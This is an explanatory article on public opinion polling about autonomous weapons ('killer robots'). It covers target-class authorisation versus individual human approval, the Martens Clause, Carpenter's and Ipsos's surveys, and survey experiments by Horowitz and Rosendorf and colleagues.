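# Public opinion polls on killer robots and human approval of individual targets

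## Individual approval, target classes and what a poll can measure

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners who want to outlaw these weapons call them "killer robots". Since 2013 pollsters and political scientists have asked the public about them, usually only whether people are for or against them in general. Diplomats and military lawyers now debate the narrower question of whether a human must approve each particular target before a weapon attacks it (individual approval), or may approve a kind of target, an area and a time and leave the machine to pick the particular targets (target-class authorisation). Some people who dislike killer robots might accept target-class authorisation and others might not, so a poll can inform this debate only if its questions distinguish between the two groups.

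Official definitions of the weapon differ by a word or two. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that acts as a guardian of the laws of war, both refer to weapons that "select and engage" targets, where engaging means using force. A June 2026 draft by the chair of the United Nations expert group on the subject put "identify" before those verbs, as Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the mechanism more plainly. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. None of this requires AI, so the definition covers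 landmines, but it excludes a missile that steers itself to a target the pilot has already chosen, however sophisticated its guidance.

### Four arrangements of human control

Ranked roughly from the most human involvement to the least, the arrangements are these:

1. Decision support: AI finds or suggests targets, and a human decides what to attack and how. The software itself applies no force.
2. Individual approval: the weapon may find and track targets by itself, but it attacks only a target that a human has approved.
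3. Supervision: the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a human watches and can stop it.
4. Target-class authorisation: a human approves a kind of target, an area and a time, and the machine picks the particular targets.

The Pentagon labels weapons semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous or autonomous, while academics prefer to say a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly matches semi-autonomous and "on the loop" is closest to operator-supervised.

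These levels of control can overlap in real weapons. A supervised weapon can also have target-class authorisation, since it too works from a stored description of what to hit. Weapons differ in whether anyone is watching and has time to step in. Navies have used weapons that combine these forms of control for decades. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments are prominent in the polling literature, describes the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles. An operator normally picks the targets, but can turn on an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive at once, and has a switch to stop it.

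Approving a class of targets also differs from approving a single target. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that attack "specific target groups" a human has selected, so an officer who directs such a weapon at a column of tanks has not approved each tank. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, defines such a group to include a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

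### A drone that hunts radars

Suppose a commander sends out a drone to attack any air-defence radar inside a 20-by-20-kilometre square over the next two hours. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys its target by diving into it, works in much this way. The law professor Aurel Sari describes each step in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a library of signals from hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the drone breaks off the attack.

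Before launch, people have judged that an operating enemy radar is a lawful target, built the library of radar signals, and set how closely a signal must match it. The commander chooses the square, the two hours, and whether to launch. But no person chooses the particular radar. If four are transmitting, the drone's software determines which one it hits and when, and the commander may find out only afterwards.

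The human's role in the same mission depends on the arrangement. With decision support, software would list probable radar sites, and an officer would choose one and a weapon to use on it. With individual approval, the drone would find a radar, report back and wait for approval. With supervision, an officer would follow the drone and could call off the dive. All of these have drawbacks. Sari thinks that involving a human again before each attack slows things down so much that it defeats the purpose, and a radio link to the drone may not survive enemy jamming.

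Nobody approves the particular radar the drone attacks, which raises the question of whether the drone is under human control. Horowitz argues that the ethical difference between munitions like this one and existing weapons, arguably even a bullet, is small, because a person chose to launch it on what was presumably enough information. He concedes that a Harpy would destroy a radar on top of a school as readily as one on a military base. He also allows that a missile able to loiter for days and travel around the world could raise other questions, so even on his view much depends on how large an area the weapon can search and for how long.

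The ICRC notes that the user does not choose the object that triggers the strike and will probably not know which object it is. In its view, people must make the legal judgments, and nobody is making them after launch. The commander therefore has to be satisfied before launch that every strike the drone could make, anywhere in the square and at any time in the two hours, would be lawful. This is feasible only with tight limits on targets, area and duration.

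Sari objects that one part of verifying a target cannot happen before launch. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. He divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the kind of object in law, and confirming that this particular object is of that kind. An operator can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. With a radar-hunting drone, people do the classifying in advance and the machine does the rest. Sari concludes that the law must let machines do some of the checking, provided the operator can predict how they will do it and account for it afterwards. One could instead argue that only a human may do the checking, and therefore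 that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful. Sari notes that a few commentators accept that conclusion, though the ICRC does not.

Some of the disagreement is over what "select" means. Sari points out in the longer paper that "selecting a target" may cover both the operator's choice of a category and the machine's discovery of an instance, or only the discovery. The commander and the drone select the radar together under the broad meaning, while the drone selects it alone under the narrow one. Survey respondents who read that a weapon "selects" its targets have to guess which meaning is intended.

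According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group explained shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026 that a weapon that picks its own targets within a class set by humans still fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon. The radar drone is therefore an autonomous weapon under that description, but this does not settle whether anyone should be allowed to use it.

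### Who wants which rule

Turkey gave one of the clearest official statements for the permissive view. Its delegate told the same United Nations meeting that the text leaves room for autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and that human control need not mean constant direct control. The delegate's examples were self-protection and navigation rather than attack, but target-class authorisation relies on the same principle. The Senate bill would also rely on a timeframe, an area and a set of potential targets fixed in advance.

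The ICRC's position is in between and depends on the target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The radar drone could be allowed if the commander also kept to the limits on area, time and the presence of civilians. But the ICRC would ban every autonomous weapon that targets people. For attacks on people, this comes close to requiring individual approval, because a human rather than a sensor matching a profile would have to choose whom to attack.

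Requiring human approval of every individual target, including radars, is stricter than objecting to autonomous weapons in general. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes the company's red line as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. That wording does not make clear whether a commander who draws a square on a map counts as involved.

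American policy has been looser than any of this. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require that judgment for each target, and the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego reports that President Trump has ordered a revision to speed up deployment. The international talks have not settled anything either. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on 21 November 2026 states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status, after Russia refused the word "negotiate".

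### Why polls entered the debate

The Martens Clause gives public opinion a legal relevance in the debate over killer robots that it lacks in most arguments about military equipment. The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Later treaties repeat it with small changes. In the version in Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, people in cases "not covered by the law in force" remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience".

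Campaigners argue roughly that no treaty deals with autonomous weapons by name, so there is a gap in the law, and that the public conscience counts where there is such a gap. They say the public is revolted by machines that choose whom to kill, and that this revulsion is therefore a legal as well as a political reason against the weapons. Their evidence for the revulsion comes from polls, including Charli Carpenter's 2013 US survey and the Ipsos surveys that began in 2017. Millar and Moon go further in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, their paper on autonomous weapons. Diplomats keep saying that humans must retain "meaningful human control" but keep failing to define it, so Millar and Moon argue that the public conscience should help define it. If so, what people think of the radar drone would matter a great deal.

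The ICRC itself holds that the ordinary rules on sparing civilians already restrict these weapons, which makes the gap in existing law smaller than the argument requires. Legal scholars also disagree about how to interpret the clause, and some dispute whether a poll can measure conscience at all.

### What a poll can measure

Much of the polling on autonomous weapons uses online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster draws a sample from the pool, aiming for the right mix of ages, sexes and regions, and then weights the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. If people over 65 make up a fifth of the country but only a tenth of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Weighting does not correct for a difference nobody recorded, for example if people who join panels are also more at ease with technology.

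The margin of error covers only one kind of error, the chance variation in who gets sampled. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way. If those 1,000 people are divided into two groups of 500, the margin on the difference between the groups is about 6 points, so small gaps may be due to chance.

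The formula for the margin of error assumes that people were picked at random, but panel members volunteered. Some pollsters therefore publish a credibility interval instead, which is the range that probably contains the true figure, given a statistical model that treats the weighted sample as representative of the population. The two are usually similar in size. Neither accounts for bad question wording, which is probably the bigger worry with a subject as strange as this one.

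A question's framing, the context or emphasis it gives, can distort the answers. Millar and Moon compare asking whether a government should develop and use autonomous weapons with asking whether it should do so "to guard against terrorism". Without that context, people have to imagine the weapons' use for themselves, quite possibly from the *Terminator* films. When the question mentions terrorism, anger at terrorists may carry over to the answer about the weapon. Millar and Moon cite a 1998 experiment in which people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager then demanded harsher punishment for somebody else's carelessness. Because that experiment was about punishment, it makes the carry-over plausible but doesn't show that it happens with weapons.

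Researchers can measure the effect of framing with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and trace differences in the answers to the wording. One group normally gets a baseline condition with no extra information. This is useful for comparison, but it isn't neutral if respondents rely on films for their idea of killer robots.

Acquiescence is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. When asked whether they agree that a human should approve every target, some people will say yes because that is the easy answer. Some of the same people might also agree that a commander should be free to authorise a class of targets in advance. Pollsters can see how much of the agreement is real by giving half the sample one statement and the other half its opposite. Asking people to choose between the two rules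 avoids much of the problem.

People sometimes make up answers to poll questions on the spot. Millar and Moon imagine a poll on whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents could answer from their views on terrorism without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, and the results would not distinguish their answers from considered opinions. Most people have probably never had to compare approving one radar as a target with approving all the radars in a square, so a question about individual approval runs the same risk unless it first explains who picks the particular target. If the question says only "without human intervention", respondents have to decide for themselves whether the commander who drew the square has intervened.

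## Polls that ask whether people support or oppose autonomous weapons

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that states should heed the many people who find autonomous weapons shocking, but it had only anecdotal evidence of how many there were. To measure this reaction, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, added questions to an online survey of 1,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov ran from 10 to 12 May 2013.

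### Carpenter's survey

Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* gives the full wording of her survey questions. Respondents read that humans pilot drones remotely but some countries were working on robotic weapons able to make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". She asked how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. She then described a campaign by non-profit groups for a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", and asked whether they would support it.

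| Answer | Using the weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat against | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly against | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 26% favoured them, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. When asked about the campaign to ban them, 53% supported it and 19% opposed it. Some of those who opposed the campaign did not object to a ban itself, but thought only the military should make such decisions.

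Critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter included a wording experiment in the poll. She asked half the sample for their opinion of "robotic weapons" and the other half for their opinion of "lethal robots". In the treaty question, half read about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and concluded that people's fear came from the weapons rather than the label.

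The test was weak, though. Millar and Moon, who otherwise approve of the survey's design, find the result unsurprising because "killer" is easy to miss in the campaign's name and "lethal" can be a neutral word, as in "lethal dose". All respondents had also just read the words "robotic weapons" in the introduction. With 500 people per version, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

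The university's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that 73% of active-duty personnel in Carpenter's survey opposed the weapons, 65% of them strongly, as did 63% of veterans and 62% of people with family in the military. It gives no subgroup sizes. Active-duty troops make up well under 1% of American adults, so a nationally representative sample of 1,000 would include fewer than ten. Even with 30, the margin of error on the 73% would be about 16 points.

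A later poll found that people who had served in the military were more accepting of autonomous weapons than the public was. In November 2022 YouGov asked Americans whether it would be morally acceptable for a military AI robot to be able to decide whether to kill someone. Overall, 58% called it unacceptable and 21% acceptable, which is close to Carpenter's result. But 37% of current and former military personnel found it acceptable, compared with 15% of people with military relatives. YouGov asked a different question and grouped serving troops with veterans, so its poll doesn't strictly contradict Carpenter's, but it casts doubt on the claim that soldiers are the strongest opponents.

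Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. She described the comments in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, after coding about half of them. Opponents most often wrote that machines cannot match a person's judgement of a situation. Others wrote about accountability, empathy or machine error, and a good number found the idea terrifying or repulsive. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. In a 2014 article for Good Authority, Carpenter added that hardly anyone mentioned one of the main moral arguments for the weapons, that they might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. Very few opponents mentioned a robot uprising.

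She reads the comments as evidence that the opposition rests mainly on moral principle. Some of it clearly does, as when one respondent wrote that killing should be subject to conscience, which machines lack. But the complaint that machines judge situations badly is also a prediction about technology, and people who make it might change their minds if the machines improved.

Carpenter's treatment of the 18% who were not sure is more doubtful. She argued on Duck of Minerva that they lean towards caution, and quoted several who said roughly that, but she did not say how many did. In a later post there, she called the survey "very preliminary" while defending it against the experiments Horowitz had built on it.

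### The Ipsos surveys of 2017, 2018 and 2020

The market research company Ipsos has asked a similar question around the world three times, using online panels. In the 2018 version, reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing lethal autonomous weapons systems. These would be capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike present-day drones, "where humans select and attack targets". Ipsos then asked respondents how they felt about the use of such systems in war.

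| Wave | Countries | Sample | Ages | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 24 | 11,500 | 16–64 | 24% | 56% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 16–64 | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 16–74 | 21% | 61% | 17% |

The minimum age was 18 in a few countries. The 2017 sample size does not match the country samples of 500 or 1,000 that Ipsos described, which would add up to about 18,000. Human Rights Watch counts 23 countries for that year, apparently leaving out Saudi Arabia.

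Ipsos reports 61% opposition for 2020, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, both report 62%. The country figures in the campaign's *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* average 61.4%, so 61% is the better number, though the difference matters little.

In India, 60% of respondents supported autonomous weapons in 2017, 50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020, when it was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents. In Israel, support and opposition were both at 41% in 2018, but opposition had risen to 53% by 2020. Opposition was highest in Turkey in 2018 (78%) and in Sweden in 2020 (76%). Ipsos warns that its samples in India, Israel, Turkey and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

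India also shows how much the global average depends on giving each country equal weight. Ipsos interviewed between 500 and 1,000 people in each country regardless of its size, so India counts for no more than Belgium. Weighting the 2020 results by population would give India and China more than half the total weight and lower opposition to roughly 50%. Neither method is obviously the right way to measure a "public conscience", but the "three in five people" figure is better described as an average across countries than as a share of the world's population.

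Men supported the weapons more often than women in every wave: 29% to 20% in 2017, 26% to 18% in 2018 and 26% to 17% in 2020. The gap in support was widest among Americans in 2017, when 45% of men and 23% of women supported the weapons. Opposition differed much less, at 60% of men and 63% of women in 2020, because more women were unsure. Carpenter had found that American men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons, and that women were more often unsure.

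Age made a bigger difference to opposition. In the 2020 wave, 54% of people under 35 opposed the weapons, compared with 69% of those aged 50 to 74, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

In 2018 and 2020, Ipsos also asked people who opposed the weapons to choose one or more reasons from a list. In both years, 66% of these opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line "because machines should not be allowed to kill". Campaigners often quote this figure. Since opponents were 61% of the sample, it represents about 40% of all respondents. Calculated the same way, about a third of all respondents in 2020 objected that the weapons would be unaccountable, and about a quarter worried about technical failures, a concern that a more reliable weapon would address.

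Ipsos included the moral objection in a ready-made list, so some respondents may have chosen it because it sounded right. Carpenter's respondents had raised similar objections without a list, so it is unlikely that Ipsos's respondents got the idea from the list. Ipsos didn't ask supporters whether they also felt some moral unease, so we don't know how many did.

### Who paid for the 2017 wave

The Campaign commissioned the 2018 and 2020 waves, but Ipsos most likely asked the 2017 question on its own account. *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, Ipsos' press release for 2017, names no client and describes the survey as part of the company's monthly international polling. Mines Action Canada's *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems* also treats the results as Ipsos's own. Mines Action Canada co-founded the Campaign and would have had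 little reason to hide a commission. When the Campaign later compared the waves, it claimed to have commissioned only the later ones.

The change of client matters because the question's wording changed at the same time. The 2017 question, which Mines Action Canada quotes in full, refers to "autonomous weapons systems" and describes them as already capable of choosing their own targets. The 2018 version added "lethal" and changed "are capable" to "would be capable". Ipsos stated in 2021 that respondents in all three surveys had seen the same text, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* acknowledges a slight revision. The motive may have been innocent, since diplomats at the United Nations include "lethal" in the term.

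### Did opposition really rise?

Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, said in 2019 that public sentiment was "hardening", based on the rise in average opposition from 56% to 61%. The three countries added in 2018 did not cause the rise. The 23 countries polled in both waves averaged 61.0% opposition in 2018, the same as all 26, because high opposition in Colombia and the Netherlands offset low opposition in Israel.

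Human Rights Watch (2019) published the change from 2017 to 2018 for eleven of the 23 countries, and subtracting it from the 2018 figure gives the 2017 figure. Ipsos and Mines Action Canada give the 2017 figures for four more countries directly. For the remaining eight, Human Rights Watch gave only the direction and rough size of the change, which is enough to put the average rise between 4 and 5 points. The table shows opposition in some of the countries where it changed most, with the 2020 figures from Human Rights Watch (2021).

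| Opposed | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 60% | 53% |
| Turkey | 57% | 78% | 73% |
| France | 46% | 59% | 47% |
| Sweden | 62% | 71% | 76% |
| United States | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| Brazil | 52% | 46% | 62% |
| Russia | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| Average of the same 23 countries | 56–57% | 61.0% | 61.5% |

Average opposition across the same 23 countries therefore did rise between 2017 and 2018, and by too much to be sampling error, most of which cancels out over that many countries. Nearly all of the rise came from China, Turkey, France, Poland, Hungary and South Korea. Across the other 17 countries, opposition rose by at most about one point on average, and in Russia it fell by ten points.

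It is unclear whether the word "lethal" caused the 5-point change. Carpenter's comparison of "lethal robots" with "robotic weapons" gives some reason to doubt that the word has a large effect, but her test could have missed a 5-point effect. The uneven results across countries are better evidence against this explanation. A more alarming question should have raised opposition in most countries, yet opposition fell in nine of the 23. However, the word may have a stronger effect in some translations than in others, and the 24-point change in China in under two years looks more like the result of a change in the question or the sample than a change in opinion.

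Another reason for caution is that opposition in France rose by 13 points and then fell by 12. Ipsos put the credibility interval for a 2018 sample of 1,000 at plus or minus 5 points after allowing for weighting, so two such samples would have to differ by about 7 points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. Both French changes were well above that. Opinion might have moved that far and back in four years, but a difference in who answered the survey seems at least as likely.

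The wording stayed the same between 2018 and 2020, and average opposition in the 26 countries polled both times rose only from 61.0% to 61.2%. Even that comparison slightly favors the Campaign, because Ipsos included people aged 65 to 74 for the first time in 2020, and older people oppose the weapons more. Human Rights Watch reports 68% opposition in 2020 among people aged 50 to 64, one point below Ipsos's figure for everyone from 50 to 74. People over 65 are probably about a tenth of the sample, so they would add about one point to the total, and opposition in 2020 would have been about 60% without them.

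Across the three waves, opposition rose only once, in a handful of countries and when the wording changed, and then stayed flat for two years. This is weak evidence that opposition is growing. There is stronger evidence that opposition is widespread, as it exceeded half the sample in 22 of 26 countries in 2018 and 26 of 28 in 2020.

### Asking about a ban

Pollsters have sometimes asked only whether people want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which is a different question from whether they dislike the weapons. In Britain in 2013, YouGov found that 44% favoured signing an international agreement to ban fully autonomous weapons, 27% were against and 30% did not know. But 54% expected robots to be fighting in many battles within 20 years.

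Support for a ban was much higher when YouGov polled ten European countries for the Campaign in October 2019. Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that 73% thought their country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems", 13% did not, and 14% were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support ranged from 60% in Finland, where 28% did not know, to 81% in Ireland. It was similar among women (74%) and men (71%), though more men (17%) than women (10%) were opposed.

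Ipsos polled eight of the ten countries in 2020. Support for a ban in those eight averages 74%, about ten points more than opposition to using the weapons. Some people who are undecided about the weapons may well think a treaty is prudent. The gap could also reflect people's tendency to agree with survey statements. Respondents only had to agree that their government should "work towards" something, and the question as Human Rights Watch quotes it doesn't explain what the weapons are or what a country might give up by renouncing them. Carpenter, who let people choose between supporting and opposing the campaign, found no such gap.

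### The surveys of 2024 and 2026

Ipsos polled on the subject again for Lex International, interviewing 20,025 people in 27 countries between 20 September and 4 October 2024. *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (Ipsos, 2024) describes the method but gives no results, so by itself it doesn't show whether opinion has changed.

The 2024 sample is suitable for comparison with 2020, but the questions make comparison difficult. The 27 countries are those of 2020 without Russia, the age range is nearly the same, and dropping Russia from the 2020 results leaves average opposition at 61.5%. However, Ipsos describes the 2024 poll as covering both the development and the use of autonomous weapons, whereas the earlier waves covered only use in war. People may be more willing to let their government develop a weapon, perhaps as a deterrent, than to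 see it used. Continuing the series would require a separate question on use, with the same description of the weapons as in the earlier waves.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The survey asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how much they left to the machine. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who saw AI in general as beneficial and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were more favourable to all six uses. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for support of fully autonomous lethal force.

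Carpenter and Ipsos asked only about autonomous weapons, so their polls couldn't show whether people objected to the autonomy or just to a frightening new weapon. Jungherr and colleagues found less hostility to lethal uses of AI that kept a human involved, which makes the second explanation less likely. Their respondents ranked full autonomy last of six uses, but some may still have been willing to accept it, so the ranking doesn't show that a majority is opposed.

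## Experiments that vary the circumstances

Carpenter and Ipsos did not tell people why an army would use an autonomous weapon or how well it would work. Other researchers have run survey experiments that supply those details, to find out how much opposition remains when people are told that the weapon saves soldiers' lives or makes fewer mistakes than a human.

### Horowitz's 2016 experiments

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) used a question close to Carpenter's as the baseline condition. Of the Americans who answered it, 38% supported autonomous weapons, 48% opposed them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher than Carpenter's 26%, but Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, so the difference may reflect who took part rather than a change in opinion since 2013.

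He also described missions in which the weapons either protected American troops or were used offensively, and either worked better than the alternatives or did not. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that support was 61% when the weapons protected troops and were more effective, and 41% when they were used offensively and were no more effective.

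Those two scenarios differ in both purpose and effectiveness, so the 20-point difference is the combined effect of the two advantages. The 41% is barely above the baseline's 38%, which suggests that describing a mission had little effect by itself and that the benefits accounted for most of the change in opinion.

Horowitz also found more support for developing the weapons when respondents read that others were developing them. In a lecture covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms suddenly "go away" once adversaries have the technology. That is probably too strong, since people can have qualms about a weapon and still support it because an enemy is building it.

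### Carpenter's objections

Carpenter responded on Duck of Minerva soon after Horowitz's paper came out. She thought he had asked leading questions, and wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had told people that the weapons would go haywire or slaughter civilians. Her own respondents had given civilian deaths, malfunctions and a greater likelihood of war as reasons for opposing the weapons, and he tested none of these.

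Carpenter supported this with research on nuclear weapons, which had inspired Horowitz's design. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had found Americans more willing to use nuclear weapons when the circumstances favoured it. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein repeated the study and found that willingness depended heavily on how many civilians would die. Carpenter said the original researchers hadn't bothered to measure this, but a reader corrected her in the comments. In one of the original study's scenarios, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a laboratory but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even then, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it. The correction slightly weakens her wider argument, which relied on the public's conscience holding firm under pressure.

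Her deeper objection was that Horowitz had measured when people will set aside their moral beliefs for practical reasons if an expert invites them to, rather than measuring conscience. She compared this to asking about torture in a "ticking bomb" scenario that assumes torture works. Some people then say they would support it, but this doesn't show that there is no moral norm against torture. She would find out what the public's conscience requires by asking a plain question and letting people explain their answers.

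Carpenter also pointed out that 50% of respondents still opposed the weapons after reading the favourable information. That figure must come from a less favourable scenario, because 61% supported the weapons in the most favourable one, leaving at most 39% opposed.

### Horowitz's reply

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that the one-sidedness was deliberate. Carpenter had already shown that most people start out opposed, so Horowitz wanted to know how firm that opposition was. If people had stayed opposed after being told that the weapons would protect troops and work better, this would have been especially strong evidence of public opposition. He expected that describing the weapons as worse than the alternatives would increase opposition, and agreed that somebody should test it. He also denied that every condition favoured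 the weapons, since he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective.

He noted that his baseline leaned the same way as Carpenter's survey, which gave him more confidence in his convenience sample. He also criticized her plain question because people who dislike all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones, so their answers mix a view about autonomy with a view about weapons. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to his own baseline.

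Horowitz denied having claimed to measure conscience. He had argued that opinion was still too malleable for anyone to say that the weapons violate the public conscience. He added that nothing in the Martens Clause limits conscience to moral beliefs held regardless of consequences, and that weighing good and bad consequences can itself be a way of reaching a moral judgement. He also doubted that answers to open-ended questions reveal conscience reliably, because moral attitudes are often unconscious and people struggle to put them into words.

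Horowitz set out to show that a sizeable minority of Americans change their answer when they read about a military benefit, and his one-sided design is good enough for that. Carpenter is right that it can't show where opinion would settle if people also heard the case against the weapons. Her claim about conscience is harder to assess, because Horowitz asked people what they supported, not what they thought was wrong. Someone who accepts the weapon to save soldiers may be overriding their conscience or following it. Asking in every condition whether using the weapon would be morally wrong would help to distinguish the two. Polls can't settle the legal question of whether such a person's answer should count as "public conscience". Horowitz and Carpenter agree that public opinion is open to manipulation, and Horowitz follows the philosopher Peter Asaro in treating opinion as only one part of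 the public conscience.

### Error rates, responsibility and dignity

Surveys can reduce the effect of a general dislike of weapons by making people choose between two weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) used this approach in June 2022 with 999 Americans from the online platform Prolific. Respondents read that a United Nations-mandated force was fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria and had found a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot "decides which target to hit", or an autonomous drone, whose computer program decides "without further human input". Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers varied what respondents learned about that risk, and about 200 people read each version.

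| Information about mistakes | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to misidentify civilians | about 13% |
| Remote-controlled drone modestly more likely to | about 61% |
| Remote-controlled drone much more likely to | about 66% |

The last three percentages are approximate because they come from the study's odds ratios. The odds of an answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who gave it. In the control group, the odds were 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Telling respondents that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0, to 0.15, or a share of 13%. Telling them that the autonomous drone had a modest advantage multiplied the odds by another 10.2, to 1.55, or 61%. The final rise, to 66%, could easily be due to chance.

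Respondents had to choose between a human pilot and an autonomous drone, so anybody with even a slight preference for the pilot chose the pilot. More than 7% of Americans may therefore be willing to tolerate an autonomous drone. The forced choice may also explain most of the gap between the 7% and Horowitz's 38%.

A separate survey of 300 Americans helps to explain why so many people switched. Respondents given no figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. But correcting that belief didn't remove the preference for a pilot, since about 87% still chose one when the risks were equal. Most of them seem to have preferred a human but been unwilling to accept many more civilian deaths to have one. About a third stuck with the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer. These people look like the principled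 opponents Carpenter had in mind, though some may not have believed the numbers.

A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This made no detectable difference. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose that drone, and few people mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

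The evidence on human dignity is weaker because it doesn't come from random assignment. A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the original respondents whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and what they thought of a machine that carried out executions autonomously. People who scored higher on this scale were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, part of the correlation is built into the scale, since someone who believes that only humans should kill humans has largely answered the drone question already. When the survey of 1,037 people asked about dignity directly, 71% saw no difference between the drones, though 41% thought it less ethical to be killed by a computer program than by a human pilot. Many people do object on moral grounds, but they don't seem to think of their objection in terms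 of dignity.

### The same test in four countries

One worry about the Boko Haram scenario is that people will accept almost anything against terrorists, as Millar and Moon had warned when they criticised questions that mention terrorism. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a new preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. They varied the information about targeting errors and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

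Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that who the enemy was made no significant difference, and that people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, although support was higher in China than elsewhere. These results make it less likely that the American findings depended on terrorism or on something peculiar to Americans. They don't fully answer Millar and Moon, because people may be just as angry at an aggressive state as at terrorists.

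People in four quite different countries responded similarly to error rates. That may be a better guide to what people care about than the level of support in any one country, given how sharply Ipsos's figures for China swung between waves.

### Moral conviction and concern with outcomes

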